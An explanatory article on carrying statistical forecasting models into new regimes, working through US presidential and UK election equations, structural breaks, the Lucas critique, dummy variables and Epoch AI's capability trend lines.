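# Forecasting models carried into new regimes, from elections to AI progress

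## What it means to carry a forecasting model into new conditions

A forecasting model is a rule for predicting something not yet known from something known. Forecasters usually derive the rule by fitting an equation that links past outcomes to the conditions that came before them. Economists forecast inflation and output this way, political scientists forecast elections, and researchers now use similar fits to forecast the abilities of AI systems. The method becomes less reliable when the new case arises under different conditions, such as a later era, another country, a new technology or a changed law. A *regime* is a period or place in which the process that produces the data stays roughly the same. *Transfer* means using a model fitted in one regime to forecast in another.

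### Two equations with the same form

The political scientist Alan Abramowitz (2004), in *When Good Forecasts Go Bad*, forecast that year's American presidential election three months ahead. He used an equation fitted to the fourteen elections from 1948 to 2000:

vote = 50.75 + 0.107 × approval + 0.818 × growth − 5.14 × term

Here "vote" is the percentage of the two-party vote that goes to the president's party. "Approval" is the president's approval rating minus his disapproval rating in the last Gallup poll of June, and "growth" is the annualized growth of real GDP in the first half of the year. "Term" is 0 if the party has held the White House for one term and 1 if longer. For George W. Bush the inputs were −1, 3.75 and 0, which gives 50.75 − 0.11 + 3.07, or 53.7 percent. Bush won with about 51.2 percent. Political scientists call this kind of equation a *fundamentals model*, because it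 predicts the result months before the election from conditions such as the economy and time in office.

The AI counterpart is a straight line through test scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores carry meaning. Since September 2024 the record scores have mostly come from *reasoning models*, language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch fitted a line to the thirteen reasoning models that set a record on release between then and June 2026:

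ECI = 137.3 + 14.2 × years since 12 September 2024

The line reaches 170 when extended to the start of 2027. Its 90 percent *prediction interval*, the range meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the next record model's score, is 166 to 176.

Both equations have the form outcome = level + slope × predictor + error. The election equation has several predictors, one of which is a switch that lowers the level by 5.14 points when it is on. The error is whatever the predictors leave out.

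Growth and approval rise and fall within a familiar range, but the date only moves forward, so every forecast from the AI line lies outside the range of the data behind it. The date also has no effect of its own and only stands in for the money, chips and ideas that arrived over the same months. Other AI forecasts therefore use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their outcome is often *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a base model (one trained so far only to predict text) predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or performance to compute, model size and data. In the simplest kind, loss falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of compute, so taking logarithms of both quantities gives another straight line, this one sloping down.

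### What a good fit leaves open

Least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses the level and slopes that minimize the sum of squared errors on past cases. A forecaster who applies the equation to a new case also assumes that the level and slopes still hold, that the line stays straight at the predictor's new value, and that errors will be about as large as before. The forecaster cannot confirm these assumptions from the fit. Abramowitz's equation accounted for just over 90 percent of the variance in postwar results, but that percentage describes fourteen elections whose outcomes he already knew. Hendry and Doornik (1997) argue in *The Implications for Econometric Modelling of Forecast Failure* that whether a forecast fails depends purely on events in the forecast period, and that no information in the past sample can settle it.

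A well-tested model can fail badly when conditions change. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, describe a model of Britain's real stock of M1, roughly cash plus money in checking accounts. They estimated it on quarterly data from 1964 to mid-1985. It fitted well, agreed with economic theory and had stayed constant for almost a decade. But in 1984 a change in the law had introduced checking accounts that paid interest, and people began to hold far more money in them. The model had no term for that interest rate. For 1985 to 1989, forecasting one quarter ahead each time, it predicted falling real M1 during the fastest rise on record, and almost every outcome fell outside the 95 percent interval. Forecasters compute such intervals from past errors and from uncertainty about the coefficients, so the intervals assume the same continuity with the past as the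 forecasts do.

Overfitting, in which an equation picks up accidents of the sample, is a separate worry. Clements and Hendry think economists have exaggerated it as a cause of forecast failure, except where the sample is very small relative to the number of variables. A model that fits four coefficients to fourteen elections comes close to that exception. The standard safeguard is an *out-of-sample test*, which checks a model on data not used to fit it, and Abramowitz reported an average error below two points on such a test. That test could reveal overfitting, but its cases came from the same postwar run of elections, so it could not show whether 2004 belonged to the same regime.

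Abramowitz himself doubted that it did. Bush was slightly behind in the July polls, and the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of him was the widest Gallup had ever recorded. Abramowitz suspected that so polarized an electorate would give Bush less of an advantage than a first-term president normally enjoys.

### Four ways transfer fails

His suspicion concerned one coefficient, and other parts of an equation can go wrong too. Take an invented country where economic growth has always been between 0 and 4 percent, with an average of 2. The governing party's vote has followed

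vote = 50 + 2 × (growth − 2) + error

with bell-shaped errors whose standard deviation is 1 point. About 95 percent of past results therefore fell within 2 points of the line.

**The predictor leaves its past range.** Suppose a slump takes growth to −6 percent. The equation gives the party 50 − 16 = 34 percent of the vote, but it gets 44 because it has loyal supporters who vote for it whatever happens. The relation between growth and the party's vote has not changed for growth between 0 and 4 percent, but the old data held no information about slumps, so the forecast is 10 points too low.

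**The slope changes.** Voters come to care less about the economy, and each point of growth now adds 0.5 points to the government's vote instead of 2. At 4 percent growth the forecast is 54 and the result is 51; at 0 percent the forecast is 46 and the result is 49. At average growth the forecast of 50 is still right. Growth still helps the government, but less than the model assumes. In a worse case the sign of the effect would flip, and higher growth would reduce the government's vote.

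**The level shifts.** A new party appears and takes 5 points from the government at every election. Growth matters as much as before, but every forecast is now 5 points too high. The model predicts 46, 50 and 54, and the government gets 41, 45 and 49.

**The error grows.** The level and slope stay the same, but scandals and late swings raise the standard deviation of the error from 1 point to 4. The forecasts are still right on average, but the interval of plus or minus 2 points, which used to contain 95 percent of results, now contains about 38 percent, so anyone who trusts it is far too confident.

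A *structural break* is a point at which the relation between the predictors and the outcome changes, such as a change in its slope or level. The slump can occur without a break. One reason to distinguish the two cases is that a forecaster can see an unprecedented input before making the forecast, but usually discovers a changed level only from forecast errors. A single break can also change both level and slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep on three of the four measures of AI capability it examined.

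### The Lucas critique

Some breaks happen because people respond to the change whose effect a forecaster is trying to predict. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this observation to criticize how governments used economic models. Analysts at the time estimated an equation for the economy, held its coefficients fixed, fed in alternative tax or monetary policies and compared the results. Lucas argued that the coefficients summarize decisions by households and firms. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on how policy is set, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

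His treatment of inflation shows the mechanism. A seller who sees the price of her own product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. She produces somewhat more in case it is the former. Output therefore exceeds its normal path when inflation is higher than people expected. With invented numbers, suppose that each point of unexpected inflation adds 0.5 percent to output and that people have long expected 2 percent inflation. An analyst looking at the data will find

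extra output = −1 + 0.5 × inflation

and may advise the government to run inflation at 6 percent for a permanent gain of 2 percent. Once people expect 6 percent, the level drops from −1 to −3 and the gain disappears. The old equation was an accurate description of the old regime, and the policy built on it destroyed the level it relied on. The slope can move as well. If the new policy also makes the general price level more erratic, sellers learn to read less into a rise in their own prices, and the 0.5 shrinks.

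Lucas also gave an example of how large such errors can be. Earlier work had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms believed each credit was permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end have a reason to invest before it does. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated a stimulus about 4.5 times the standard estimate. He added that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller under more realistic assumptions about how quickly firms adjust.

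The critique is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it concerns only conditional forecasts of what would happen if a policy were adopted. Lucas wrote that his conclusion was of only occasional significance for short-term forecasting, since working forecasters already adjusted their equations when recent errors ran in one direction. He also noted that policy does not cause all drift in coefficients, since technological change shifts the relations of production as well. Both policy and technology can change AI trends. Lucas's argument applies directly to a law or a subsidy, which works through what companies expect and decide, while a new training method can alter a trend without any change of policy.

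### Why shifts in level do the most damage

Clements and Hendry asked which kinds of change cause *forecast failure*, meaning forecasts significantly less accurate than the model's past record would suggest. A volatile series can make every forecast poor without causing forecast failure. So can a model that omits a relevant variable, because its past errors already reflect the omission and its future errors will be about as large while conditions hold. Clements and Hendry concluded that the main cause of forecast failure is a change in the long-run average of the data, which they call a location shift.

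In one simulation, two variables each depended on the previous values of both. Changing every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the errors, while keeping the long-run averages the same, produced series that looked almost identical to those with no change. Changing only the averages, by three standard deviations, produced an obvious break.

In the invented election equation, a change in slope causes no error at average growth, and its errors in good and bad years tend to cancel, but a change in level adds its full amount to the error of every forecast. "Level" here means the outcome under ordinary conditions, which is 50, not the intercept of 46 in the equivalent equation 46 + 2 × growth. If the slope in that version falls to 0.5 while the intercept stays at 46, the average result falls to 47, so the change in slope also lowers the level by 3 points.

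A location shift also keeps producing errors in the same direction until the forecaster adjusts the model, whereas after a single freak result the next error could go either way. Clements and Hendry do not claim they can foresee the shift, and the repairs they propose, such as resetting the baseline to recent outcomes, help only from the next forecast on. Their evidence comes from theory, simulations and economic series, many of them quarterly, while a presidential forecaster has to wait four years for the next result.

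Trend lines are an important special case for AI. Clements and Hendry group a linear time trend with the level because both determine the average path of the forecasts. The date never returns to an average value, so when the slope of a trend changes, the forecast errors grow instead of canceling out. Epoch's line for the models before reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. Extended to June 2026, it reaches about 144, but the best model of that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 162. The steeper line has been accurate so far. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported a score of 166 for that OpenAI model, which Epoch had not used to fit the line. The score lies inside the line's 90 percent interval for every week from September through November 2026.

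## American presidential models across changing eras

Political scientists and economists have published fundamentals forecasts of presidential elections since the 1980s. Each election therefore tests equations that forecasters committed to before the vote, although they have often revised them between elections.

### Four equations and a forecast by hand

The longest-running equation belongs to Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, who published the first version in 1978. It uses no polls or approval ratings. The recent version, from PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation*, is

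V = 48.06 + I × (0.21 + 0.673 G − 0.721 P + 0.792 Z) + 2.25 DPER − 3.76 DUR + 3.25 WAR

V is the Democratic share of the two-party vote. I is 1 under a Democratic president and −1 under a Republican, so a good economy helps whichever party is in office. Fair defines G as real growth per person in the first three quarters of the election year, P as inflation over the 15 quarters before the election, and Z as the number of those 15 quarters in which growth per person exceeded an annual rate of 3.2 percent. DPER raises the predicted vote for a president who is running again, DUR lowers it for a party that has held the White House for two terms or more, and WAR marks the elections of 1920, 1944 and 1948.

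Political economist Douglas Hibbs's Bread and Peace model uses growth in real personal income over the term and American military deaths in foreign wars, but not incumbency. His estimates, published in the same symposium as James Campbell's *Closeness Counts in Horse Shoes, Dancing, and Forecasting*, imply that deaths in Korea lowered the Democratic vote by 9.7 points in 1952 and that deaths in Vietnam lowered it by 7.4 in 1968. Charles Tien and Michael Lewis-Beck, in *The Political Economy Model Presidential Forecast for 2024* (2024), use only the president's popularity and economic growth. Abramowitz's Time for Change equation uses those two predictors and adds a penalty for a party seeking a third term or more.

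Abramowitz's equation is the easiest to work by hand. Campbell (2008), in *Evaluating U.S. presidential election forecasts and forecasting equations*, refitted it to the fifteen elections from 1948 to 2004 and got

vote = 51.12 + 0.106 × approval + 0.724 × growth − 5.15 × term

That equation can be applied unchanged to the inputs available in August 2024. *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election* (Abramowitz 2024) reports that Joe Biden's net approval was −18, growth was 2.8 percent, and the Democrats had held the White House for one term, so "term" is 0. The forecast for Kamala Harris is 51.12 − 1.91 + 2.03, or 51.2 percent. Abramowitz's updated equation gave her a lead of 2.6 points, or 51.3 percent, and she received 49.3 percent.

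The comparison is a little rough, because Campbell's fit used growth over the first half of the year and 2.8 percent is second-quarter growth. The equation missed by 1.9 points, which is within its standard error of 2.3, even though the data used to fit it end twenty years earlier. That result is not very impressive, however, because a guess of 50 percent would have missed by only 0.7 points.

### Forecasts from 1988 to 2026

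The models won respect in 1988, when Fair's equation and several newer ones correctly predicted a win for George H. W. Bush while Michael Dukakis had a healthy lead in the polls. Four years later, Fair's equation overestimated Bush's vote by 9 points. According to Brookings' *Forecasting the Presidential Election* (1996), Fair concluded that voters look further back than the election year. Growth in 1992 was not especially bad, but voters may have blamed Bush for the slow growth of 1990 and 1991. Abramowitz's equation and one by Campbell and Kenneth Wink, both of which include opinion polls, came close in 1992. The miss therefore looks more like a fault in how Fair's equation measured the economy than a change in how voters respond to it.

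Fair later said he had last changed the specification of his equation before the 1992 election, but in 1996 Brookings described a "thoroughly revamped" equation, fitted to the elections from 1916 to 1992. That summer, the equation predicted that Bill Clinton would win 49.5 percent of the two-party vote, and he won 54.7 percent.

In August 2000, the forecasters at the American Political Science Association's meeting all expected Al Gore to win, and most expected a comfortable margin. Their forecasts ranged from 50.8 to 60.3 percent of the two-party vote. Gore got 50.3 percent and lost the Electoral College. Campbell thinks the forecasts missed partly because Gore was not the sitting president. Voters give a successor only some of the credit or blame for the president's record, but most of the elections used to fit the equations had an incumbent on the ballot. When Campbell halved the growth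 and approval inputs for successors, the average out-of-sample error of Abramowitz's equation fell from 1.9 to 1.7 points, though its largest error rose from 5.3 to 5.7. He chose one half because five elections without an incumbent were too few to estimate the fraction.

The best equation in one year was often among the worst in another. Fair's forecast of 50.8 percent was the most accurate in 2000, but his 2004 forecast missed by more than 4.5 points. On September 8, 2008, Campbell's model predicted 52.7 percent for John McCain. Lehman Brothers collapsed a week later, and McCain finished with 46.3 percent. In 2012 Campbell's forecast was within a point of Barack Obama's vote share, while Hibbs's forecast of 46.6 percent was about five points too low. Hibbs put that miss at about two of his model's standard errors and attributed it mainly to immigration and reproductive rights. He also defended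 the model as a way to measure the lasting influence of the economy and war, rather than to produce the most accurate forecast.

Abramowitz (2016) forecast that Donald Trump would win 51.4 percent of the two-party vote in 2016, but advised readers not to trust the forecast. His equation assumes that both parties nominate mainstream candidates who can unite them and that the two campaigns are about equally effective. He thought Trump violated both assumptions and that Hillary Clinton was a strong favorite. Clinton won 51.1 percent, so Abramowitz was right that Trump would fall short of the forecast, which he did by 2.5 points, but wrong about who would become president. The equation correctly predicted the next president but not the popular-vote winner, whereas most models in 2000 correctly predicted the popular-vote winner, who lost the presidency.

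Abramowitz also ran a *step-ahead test*, which predicts each case using only earlier cases. For the seven elections from 1988 to 2012, the average error was 2.2 points and the largest was 3.3, in 2000. This is a fairer test than fitting the model to all the data, but he ran it with the predictors he preferred in 2016. In 2004 he had used growth over the first half of the year, and by 2016 he used the second quarter alone. Later results could therefore still have influenced his choice of variables, even though the test kept them out of the coefficients.

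In the second quarter of 2020, real GDP growth fell outside its past range, to an annual rate below minus 30 percent, as governments closed businesses to slow the coronavirus. In Abramowitz's 2016 equation, each point of growth changed the predicted vote by just over half a point, so that quarter alone would have lowered Trump's predicted share by more than 15 points. He received 47.7 percent. Abramowitz had warned in March, in *Commentary by Alan I. Abramowitz*, that the country was in "truly uncharted territory." He made no forecast with the standard equation and later left 2020 out of the data when he refitted it. He reasoned that voters would not have blamed Trump for the slump as they would in normal times, which is a reasonable view but could not have been derived from the equation.

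Other models kept the economy but measured it differently or earlier. Enns, Colner and colleagues report in *Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024 Election* (2024) that their 2020 model used presidential approval in each state and economic data from 125 days before the vote. It called every state correctly except Georgia. Tien and Lewis-Beck's formula also predicted a Biden victory.

*Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* (Mongrain and Stegmaier, 2024) collected a dozen forecasts made by various methods. Those that rely on presidential approval, the economy or party standing gave Harris between 47.2 and 52.4 percent of the national vote, with Tien and Lewis-Beck forecasting 48.1 percent. Enns and colleagues forecast 49.7 percent and 226 electoral votes, the number of electoral votes she won. Fair's equation gave her 48.2 percent two years before the election and 49.5 percent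 a week before it.

Biden's withdrawal in July showed how much a forecast can depend on one variable. One state-level model in the collection gave the Democrats 197 electoral votes with Harris as the candidate and would have given them 322 with Biden. It credited Biden with an incumbent's advantage but had no term for voters' doubts about his age.

Midterm forecasts rely more on polls, but they make the same assumption about continuity. In August 2026 FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) put the Democrats' chance of winning the House at 85 percent, with a median popular-vote lead of 7 points, give or take 5, provided the usual predictors remain about as accurate as before. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) questioned one of those predictors, disapproval of the president. It argued that many voters who disapproved of Biden in 2022 were frustrated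 Democrats who would never have voted Republican, so a point of disapproval should lose Trump's party more votes than it lost Biden's. In the invented election equation, this would mean that the slope has changed. A Democratic win would fit both views, so only the margin of the popular vote could help show which is right.

### An audit of 58 forecasts

The statistician and journalist Nate Silver compared forecasts that academics had published before the elections of 1992 to 2008 with the results. In his main count, published in *Parlor Games and Predicting Presidential Elections* (2012), the result fell outside the 95 percent interval for 18 of 58 forecasts, when about three such misses would be expected. Silver counted every version of a model that a forecaster published. In 2008 one forecaster issued four versions, two favoring McCain and two favoring Obama, and then recommended the pair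 that agreed with the polls.

Models without polls or approval ratings did worst. Angry Bear's *Silver vs Academic Election Forecasters* reports that a regression of results on forecasts had an R-squared of 0.037, so the forecasts accounted for under 4 percent of the variation in the vote. Forecasters had claimed that some of these models accounted for 90 percent of it. According to The American Prospect's summary, Silver's remedy was to include polls.

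In *How I Think About Presidential Elections Forecasts* (Good Authority, 2012), the political scientist John Sides accepted several of Silver's criticisms but replied that the models rarely pick the wrong winner. In *Fun With Forecast Models* (Plain Blog About Politics, 2012), Jonathan Bernstein averaged the three models he considered strongest, those of Abramowitz, Hibbs, and Christopher Wlezien with Robert Erikson. The averages missed by 1.0, 0.7, 4.1, 1.7 and 1.0 points, with the only large error in 2000. Bernstein admitted that he had picked the models knowing how they had done, which a voter in 1992 could not have known.

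In 2008, Campbell had answered an earlier round of critics. He objected to scoring forecasts as right or wrong when they predict a percentage, and pointed out that Gore won more votes than Bush. He proposed comparing a forecast's error with the error a forecaster could have achieved without an equation. From 1948 to 2004, a guess of 50 percent, or of the governing party's average vote, missed by 4.5 points on average. Gallup polls taken around Labor Day missed by 4.0, and those just before the election by 2.3. On this scale, he rated three of the 2000 forecasts reasonably to quite accurate and five very inaccurate, and he complained that critics had condemned them all together. His own 2008 forecast was very inaccurate on the same scale.

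Campbell also rejected the charge that forecasters just search for equations that fit, arguing that the models apply a long-standing theory that voters judge the governing party by its record. But he conceded that the theory leaves a lot open. In 2000, Abramowitz and Thomas Holbrook both used approval, the economy and time in office, but they forecast 53.2 and 60.3 percent for Gore. Campbell suggested that forecasters who want to revise a model run the old and new versions side by side for several elections.

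Whether Silver or his critics were right depends partly on which forecasts are compared. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, averaged the errors of published fundamentals forecasts, including those that use approval ratings. A positive error in this table means the forecasts were too high for the president's party.

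| Election | Vote for the president's party (%) | Number of forecasts | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 46.6 | 6 | +3.4 |
| 1996 | 54.7 | 12 | −1.4 |
| 2000 | 50.3 | 9 | +5.0 |
| 2004 | 51.2 | 15 | +2.9 |
| 2008 | 46.3 | 16 | +2.1 |
| 2012 | 52.0 | 12 | −1.3 |
| 2016 | 51.1 | 10 | −0.6 |
| 2020 | 47.7 | 10 | +0.1 |

In the five elections that Silver studied, the average forecast missed by 2.9 points, while guessing 50 percent every time would have missed by 2.7. The forecasts still contained information, since regressing the five results on the five average forecasts gives an R-squared of about 0.55, far above Silver's figure for models without polls. Their main fault was that they overestimated the president's party, by 2.4 points on average. Bernstein's three-model averages overestimated it all five times.

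If a forecaster had read this as a lasting shift in level and subtracted 2.4 points from later forecasts, the error for 2012, 2016 and 2020 would have risen from 0.7 points, for the uncorrected averages, to 3.0. A guess of 50 percent missed by 1.8. Either the shift had ended, refitted models had absorbed it, or the run of errors over five elections was due to chance, and there are too few cases to tell which.

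### How wide the intervals should be

Silver's count of 18 misses is evidence that the forecasters' intervals were too narrow. In *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing*, Lauderdale and Linzer (2015) argue that most fundamentals forecasts overlook uncertainty about the coefficients, the choice of model, and the step from the popular vote to the Electoral College.

Campbell's refit of the Abramowitz equation shows how uncertain coefficients can be. The penalty for a third term is 5.15 points, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 8.2. The effect of a point of growth could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.2 points. Treating all the coefficients as exact gives a 95 percent prediction interval of about ±5.0 points, based on the spread of past errors. Allowing for uncertain coefficients widens it to about ±5.7 in a typical election, and more when the inputs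 are unusual.

That calculation still assumes that the model uses the right predictors. Abramowitz's and Holbrook's forecasts for 2000 differed by seven points because they measured the same three things in different but reasonable ways, and neither forecaster's interval would reflect the other's choices. Even a perfect forecast of the national popular vote could have named the wrong president in 2000 and 2016, when the popular-vote winner lost in the Electoral College.

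Lauderdale and Linzer built a state-level model of the vote whose forecasts include all of these uncertainties, and applied it to elections from 1952 to 2012. They concluded that, with predictors of typical strength, a 95 percent interval should be about ±7 points for the national vote and ±10 for a state. An interval of ±7 around 50 percent runs from 43 to 57 and contains every result since 1988. A forecast that wide can still rule out a landslide, but it is little help in predicting who will win a close election. It may also be too wide for recent elections, since the data include the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984.

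### Why good forecasters are hard to identify

Grimmer and colleagues asked how long it would take to find out which forecasters are good. Their simplest case compares a forecaster who calls the winner correctly 75 percent of the time with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5 percent chance (0.75 × 0.5) of being ahead and a 12.5 percent chance of being behind. Otherwise they are tied. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 95 percent of the time needs six elections, and one who is right 55 percent of the time needs 559.

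Telling two good forecasters apart takes even longer. If one candidate's true chance of winning were 89 percent in every election, a forecaster who always said 89 percent would need 2,588 years to establish a reliably better record than one who always said 85 percent.

Results from fifty states look like a way to speed this up, but a forecaster who is wrong about one state tends to be wrong about others in the same year. Grimmer and colleagues express the problem with a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy:

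variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

N is the number of states, T the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single success or failure, and ρ the correlation between successes in any two states in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. The same arithmetic applies when many models forecast the same election. If the correlation between forecasts of the same election were 0.5, Silver's 58 forecasts of five elections would carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

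These waiting times assume that the electoral process never changes. If different models suit different eras, as Grimmer and colleagues think likely, the comparison takes even longer. But most of their calculations score calls of the winner or stated probabilities, which ignore the size of each miss. A nine-point error like Fair's in 1992 can discredit a narrow interval after just one election. It therefore takes much less time to find evidence of overconfidence than to find evidence about which of two careful forecasters is better.

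### From landslides to a divided electorate

From 1948 to 1984, the two-party vote ranged over 24 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. In the next seven elections, no candidate reached 55 percent, and the standard deviation was 3.1. Campbell (2014), in *Issues in Presidential Election Forecasting*, attributes the change to more polarized voters and more evenly matched parties. A point of economic growth probably moved more votes when fewer voters were firmly attached to a party. If so, an equation fitted mostly to those years will have slopes too steep for the present and produce forecasts that are too lopsided. The usual statistical fix is to let each slope differ between eras, but there have been too few elections to estimate the slopes separately.

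Campbell adds that the change makes bad models look better. A model with no real information tends to predict close to the governing party's average vote, which has been 52 percent since 1948, and recent results have clustered there too. He expects approval ratings and polls to lose less predictive power than the economy and incumbency, because polarization affects what people tell pollsters as well as how they vote.

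Abramowitz's successive refits are consistent with this account. The weight on approval stayed at about a tenth of a point as he added elections, while the penalty for a third term shrank from 5.15 points in data through 2004 to just over 4 through 2012 and just under 4 through 2016. The weight on growth also fell, but he had changed the measure of growth. The averages from Grimmer and colleagues give Campbell less support. If forecasts were too lopsided, results should usually be closer than forecast, but that happened in only two of the eight elections, 2000 and 2004. Lopsided forecasts on opposite sides can cancel out in an average, so this does not refute Campbell, but steep slopes cannot explain most of the misses.

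The incumbency advantage may also be weakening. Campbell counted twelve presidents since 1900 who ran after their party had held the White House for just one term, and eleven of them won. He called such presidents "virtually assured of a second term," barring abject failure. Trump then lost in 2020, and Harris lost in 2024 after a single Democratic term. Two defeats in a row do not establish that the advantage has weakened, but they cast doubt on it, and most of the equations include it.

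### Growth and incumbents since the 1790s

Estimates of American economic growth now go back to the 1790s, so researchers can look for growth's effect on elections in eras with a very different electorate and no modern economic statistics or mass media. From 1792 to 2016, growth in the election year predicts whether the sitting president runs again and wins. The relation is positive in every era, but an extra percentage point of growth raises the probability by as little as 2.5 percentage points in one era and as much as 11.6 in another. Some of that variation may come from poor early data, since random errors in a predictor usually pull its estimated effect toward zero.

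The outcome here differs from the one in the forecasting equations because presidents who face a weak economy are less likely to run, and counting only the votes of those who do would miss part of the effect. Over the whole period, the link between growth and the size of the incumbent's vote is weak. A forecaster using a modern equation in 1800 would have had the direction of the economic effect right but could have been far off on its size. The penalty for long tenure, which Abramowitz and Fair both rely on, does not appear in the country's first century.

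## One British model from 1955 to 2024

American forecasters often revised their equations between elections, so it is hard to tell how much of a change in accuracy came from voters and how much from the revisions. In *Political Economy Models and UK Election Forecasting*, Kenny and Lewis-Beck kept one British equation the same and refitted it as they added elections.

Lewis-Beck, Nadeau and Bélanger introduced the equation in *General Election Forecasts in the United Kingdom* (2004), with a correct forecast of a Labour majority in 2001. It predicts the governing party's percentage of the total vote, rather than of the two-party vote. The predictors are the inflation rate, the percentage of people who approve of the government's record, and the number of terms the party has been in office. Inflation and approval are measured six months before the election.

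| Elections | Number | Constant | Inflation | Approval | Terms | Adjusted R² | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1997 | 12 | 42.45 | −0.94 | 0.26 | −2.94 | 0.82 | 2.32 |
| 1955–2005 | 14 | 35.22 | −0.77 | 0.36 | −1.87 | 0.74 | 2.76 |
| 1955–2017 | 17 | 29.67 | −0.63 | 0.44 | −1.39 | 0.66 | 3.39 |
| 1955–2019 | 18 | 33.74 | −0.62 | 0.33 | −1.90 | 0.43 | 4.30 |

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in results that the equation accounts for, with a deduction for the number of predictors. (The paper prints the 1955–2017 coefficient on terms as 1.39, apparently a slip for −1.39.)

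In every row, inflation and long tenure reduce the governing party's vote, and approval raises it. By 2017 the estimated effect of a point of inflation was a third smaller than in the original fit, and the effect of each term in office was about half as large. But voters' response to inflation may not have changed, because the original twelve elections were too few to measure it precisely. The original estimate of −0.94 has a standard error of 0.21, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to −0.5 and includes all the later estimates.

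The decline in fit is easier to see, and more than half of the drop in adjusted R² came from the 2019 election alone.

### The election of 2019

Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May as prime minister in July 2019 and called an election for December. Kenny and Lewis-Beck took their approval rating from July instead of June, so that it would refer to Johnson's government. In that month's poll, Ipsos' *Public see Johnson as ‘most capable PM’ vs Corbyn* (2019), 18 percent were satisfied with the government and 75 percent were dissatisfied. No government taking office in the 40 years of the series had started with a worse rating. Inflation was just under 3 percent and the Conservatives were in their third term, so the 1955–2017 equation gives

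29.67 − 0.63 × 2.9 + 0.44 × 18 − 1.39 × 3 = 31.6

or 31.7 percent with unrounded coefficients. The Conservatives won 43.6 percent.

The equation has no term for the opposition, which mattered a great deal in 2019. Ipsos MORI's *Political Monitor* (2019) for July reported that 19 percent were satisfied with the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and 69 percent were dissatisfied. Ipsos' *8 in 10 dissatisfied with how the government is running the country* (2019) reported that dissatisfaction with the government had reached 81 percent by September, yet people still thought Johnson would make a more capable prime minister than Corbyn, by 50 percent to 29. Brexit also dominated the campaign, and some people were presumably dissatisfied because Britain had not yet left the European Union, which was a reason to vote for Johnson.

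Refitting the model to newer elections made its 2019 forecast worse. The original equation, with its 1955–1997 coefficients, gives 35.6 percent for 2019, a miss of 8 points instead of 12. As Kenny and Lewis-Beck added elections up to 2017, the weight on approval rose from 0.26 to 0.44, and approval was the misleading predictor in 2019.

### What a dummy variable does

Kenny and Lewis-Beck tried measuring the predictors three months before the election and replacing inflation with unemployment, but the fit got worse. They kept 2019 in the data, since dropping it would throw away information, and added a *dummy variable*, a predictor that equals 1 for 2019 and 0 for every other election. Its coefficient was 11.94. Adjusted R² rose from 0.43 to 0.64, and the typical error fell from 4.30 points to 3.39.

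But adding the dummy has the same effect as dropping 2019. The dummy's coefficient affects only the 2019 prediction, so least squares sets it to the value that makes the 2019 error zero. The remaining 17 elections alone determine the other coefficients. The constant, the three slopes and the typical error are therefore identical to those in the 1955–2017 row of the table. Gagales gives a short proof in *The Use of Dummy in Econometric Forecasting*, which also shows that the dummy's coefficient equals the error in forecasting the omitted case, here 43.6 − 31.7, or 11.9 points.

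The dummy therefore carries no information about the next election. For 2024 Kenny and Lewis-Beck set it to 0, which gives the forecast they would have made if the 2019 election had never taken place. If they had expected 2024 to resemble 2019, they could have set it to 1 and forecast 38.7 percent instead of 26.8. Nothing in the equation helps a forecaster choose between the two values. A measure of the opposition leader's popularity might help, because it varies from one election to the next and is available before the vote.

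A dummy variable is more useful as a test for a break. Its standard error, 3.87 points, is also the standard error of the 2019 forecast, so the result was about 3.1 standard errors above what the equation predicted. If the old relation still held and the errors were bell-shaped, a miss that large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred elections. Something was probably different in 2019, but the test cannot show what changed or whether the change would last.

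### Switching to the prime minister's rating

The other repair replaced approval of the government with *net approval* of the prime minister, the percentage satisfied minus the percentage dissatisfied. Johnson's first rating was 31 percent satisfied and 38 percent dissatisfied, a net score of −7, with the rest undecided. That is poor but nothing like the government's −57. The new equation, fitted to all 18 elections, is

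vote = 47.18 − 0.62 × inflation + 0.19 × net approval − 1.89 × terms

It has no dummy variable, and its adjusted R² is 0.61. When Kenny and Lewis-Beck left the 2019 election out of the data and predicted it from the others, the error was 6.0 points, half what it had been.

They made this change after seeing the result, so they may have learned something about voters or just found a variable that fits 2019. In *Evolving Approaches to Election Forecasting*, Evans (2015) warns that with so few elections, one more can easily change which indicator fits best. Lewis-Beck and Tien, in *Forecasting Presidential Elections*, had already accepted changes that rest on theory but warned of "inadvertent curve-fitting."

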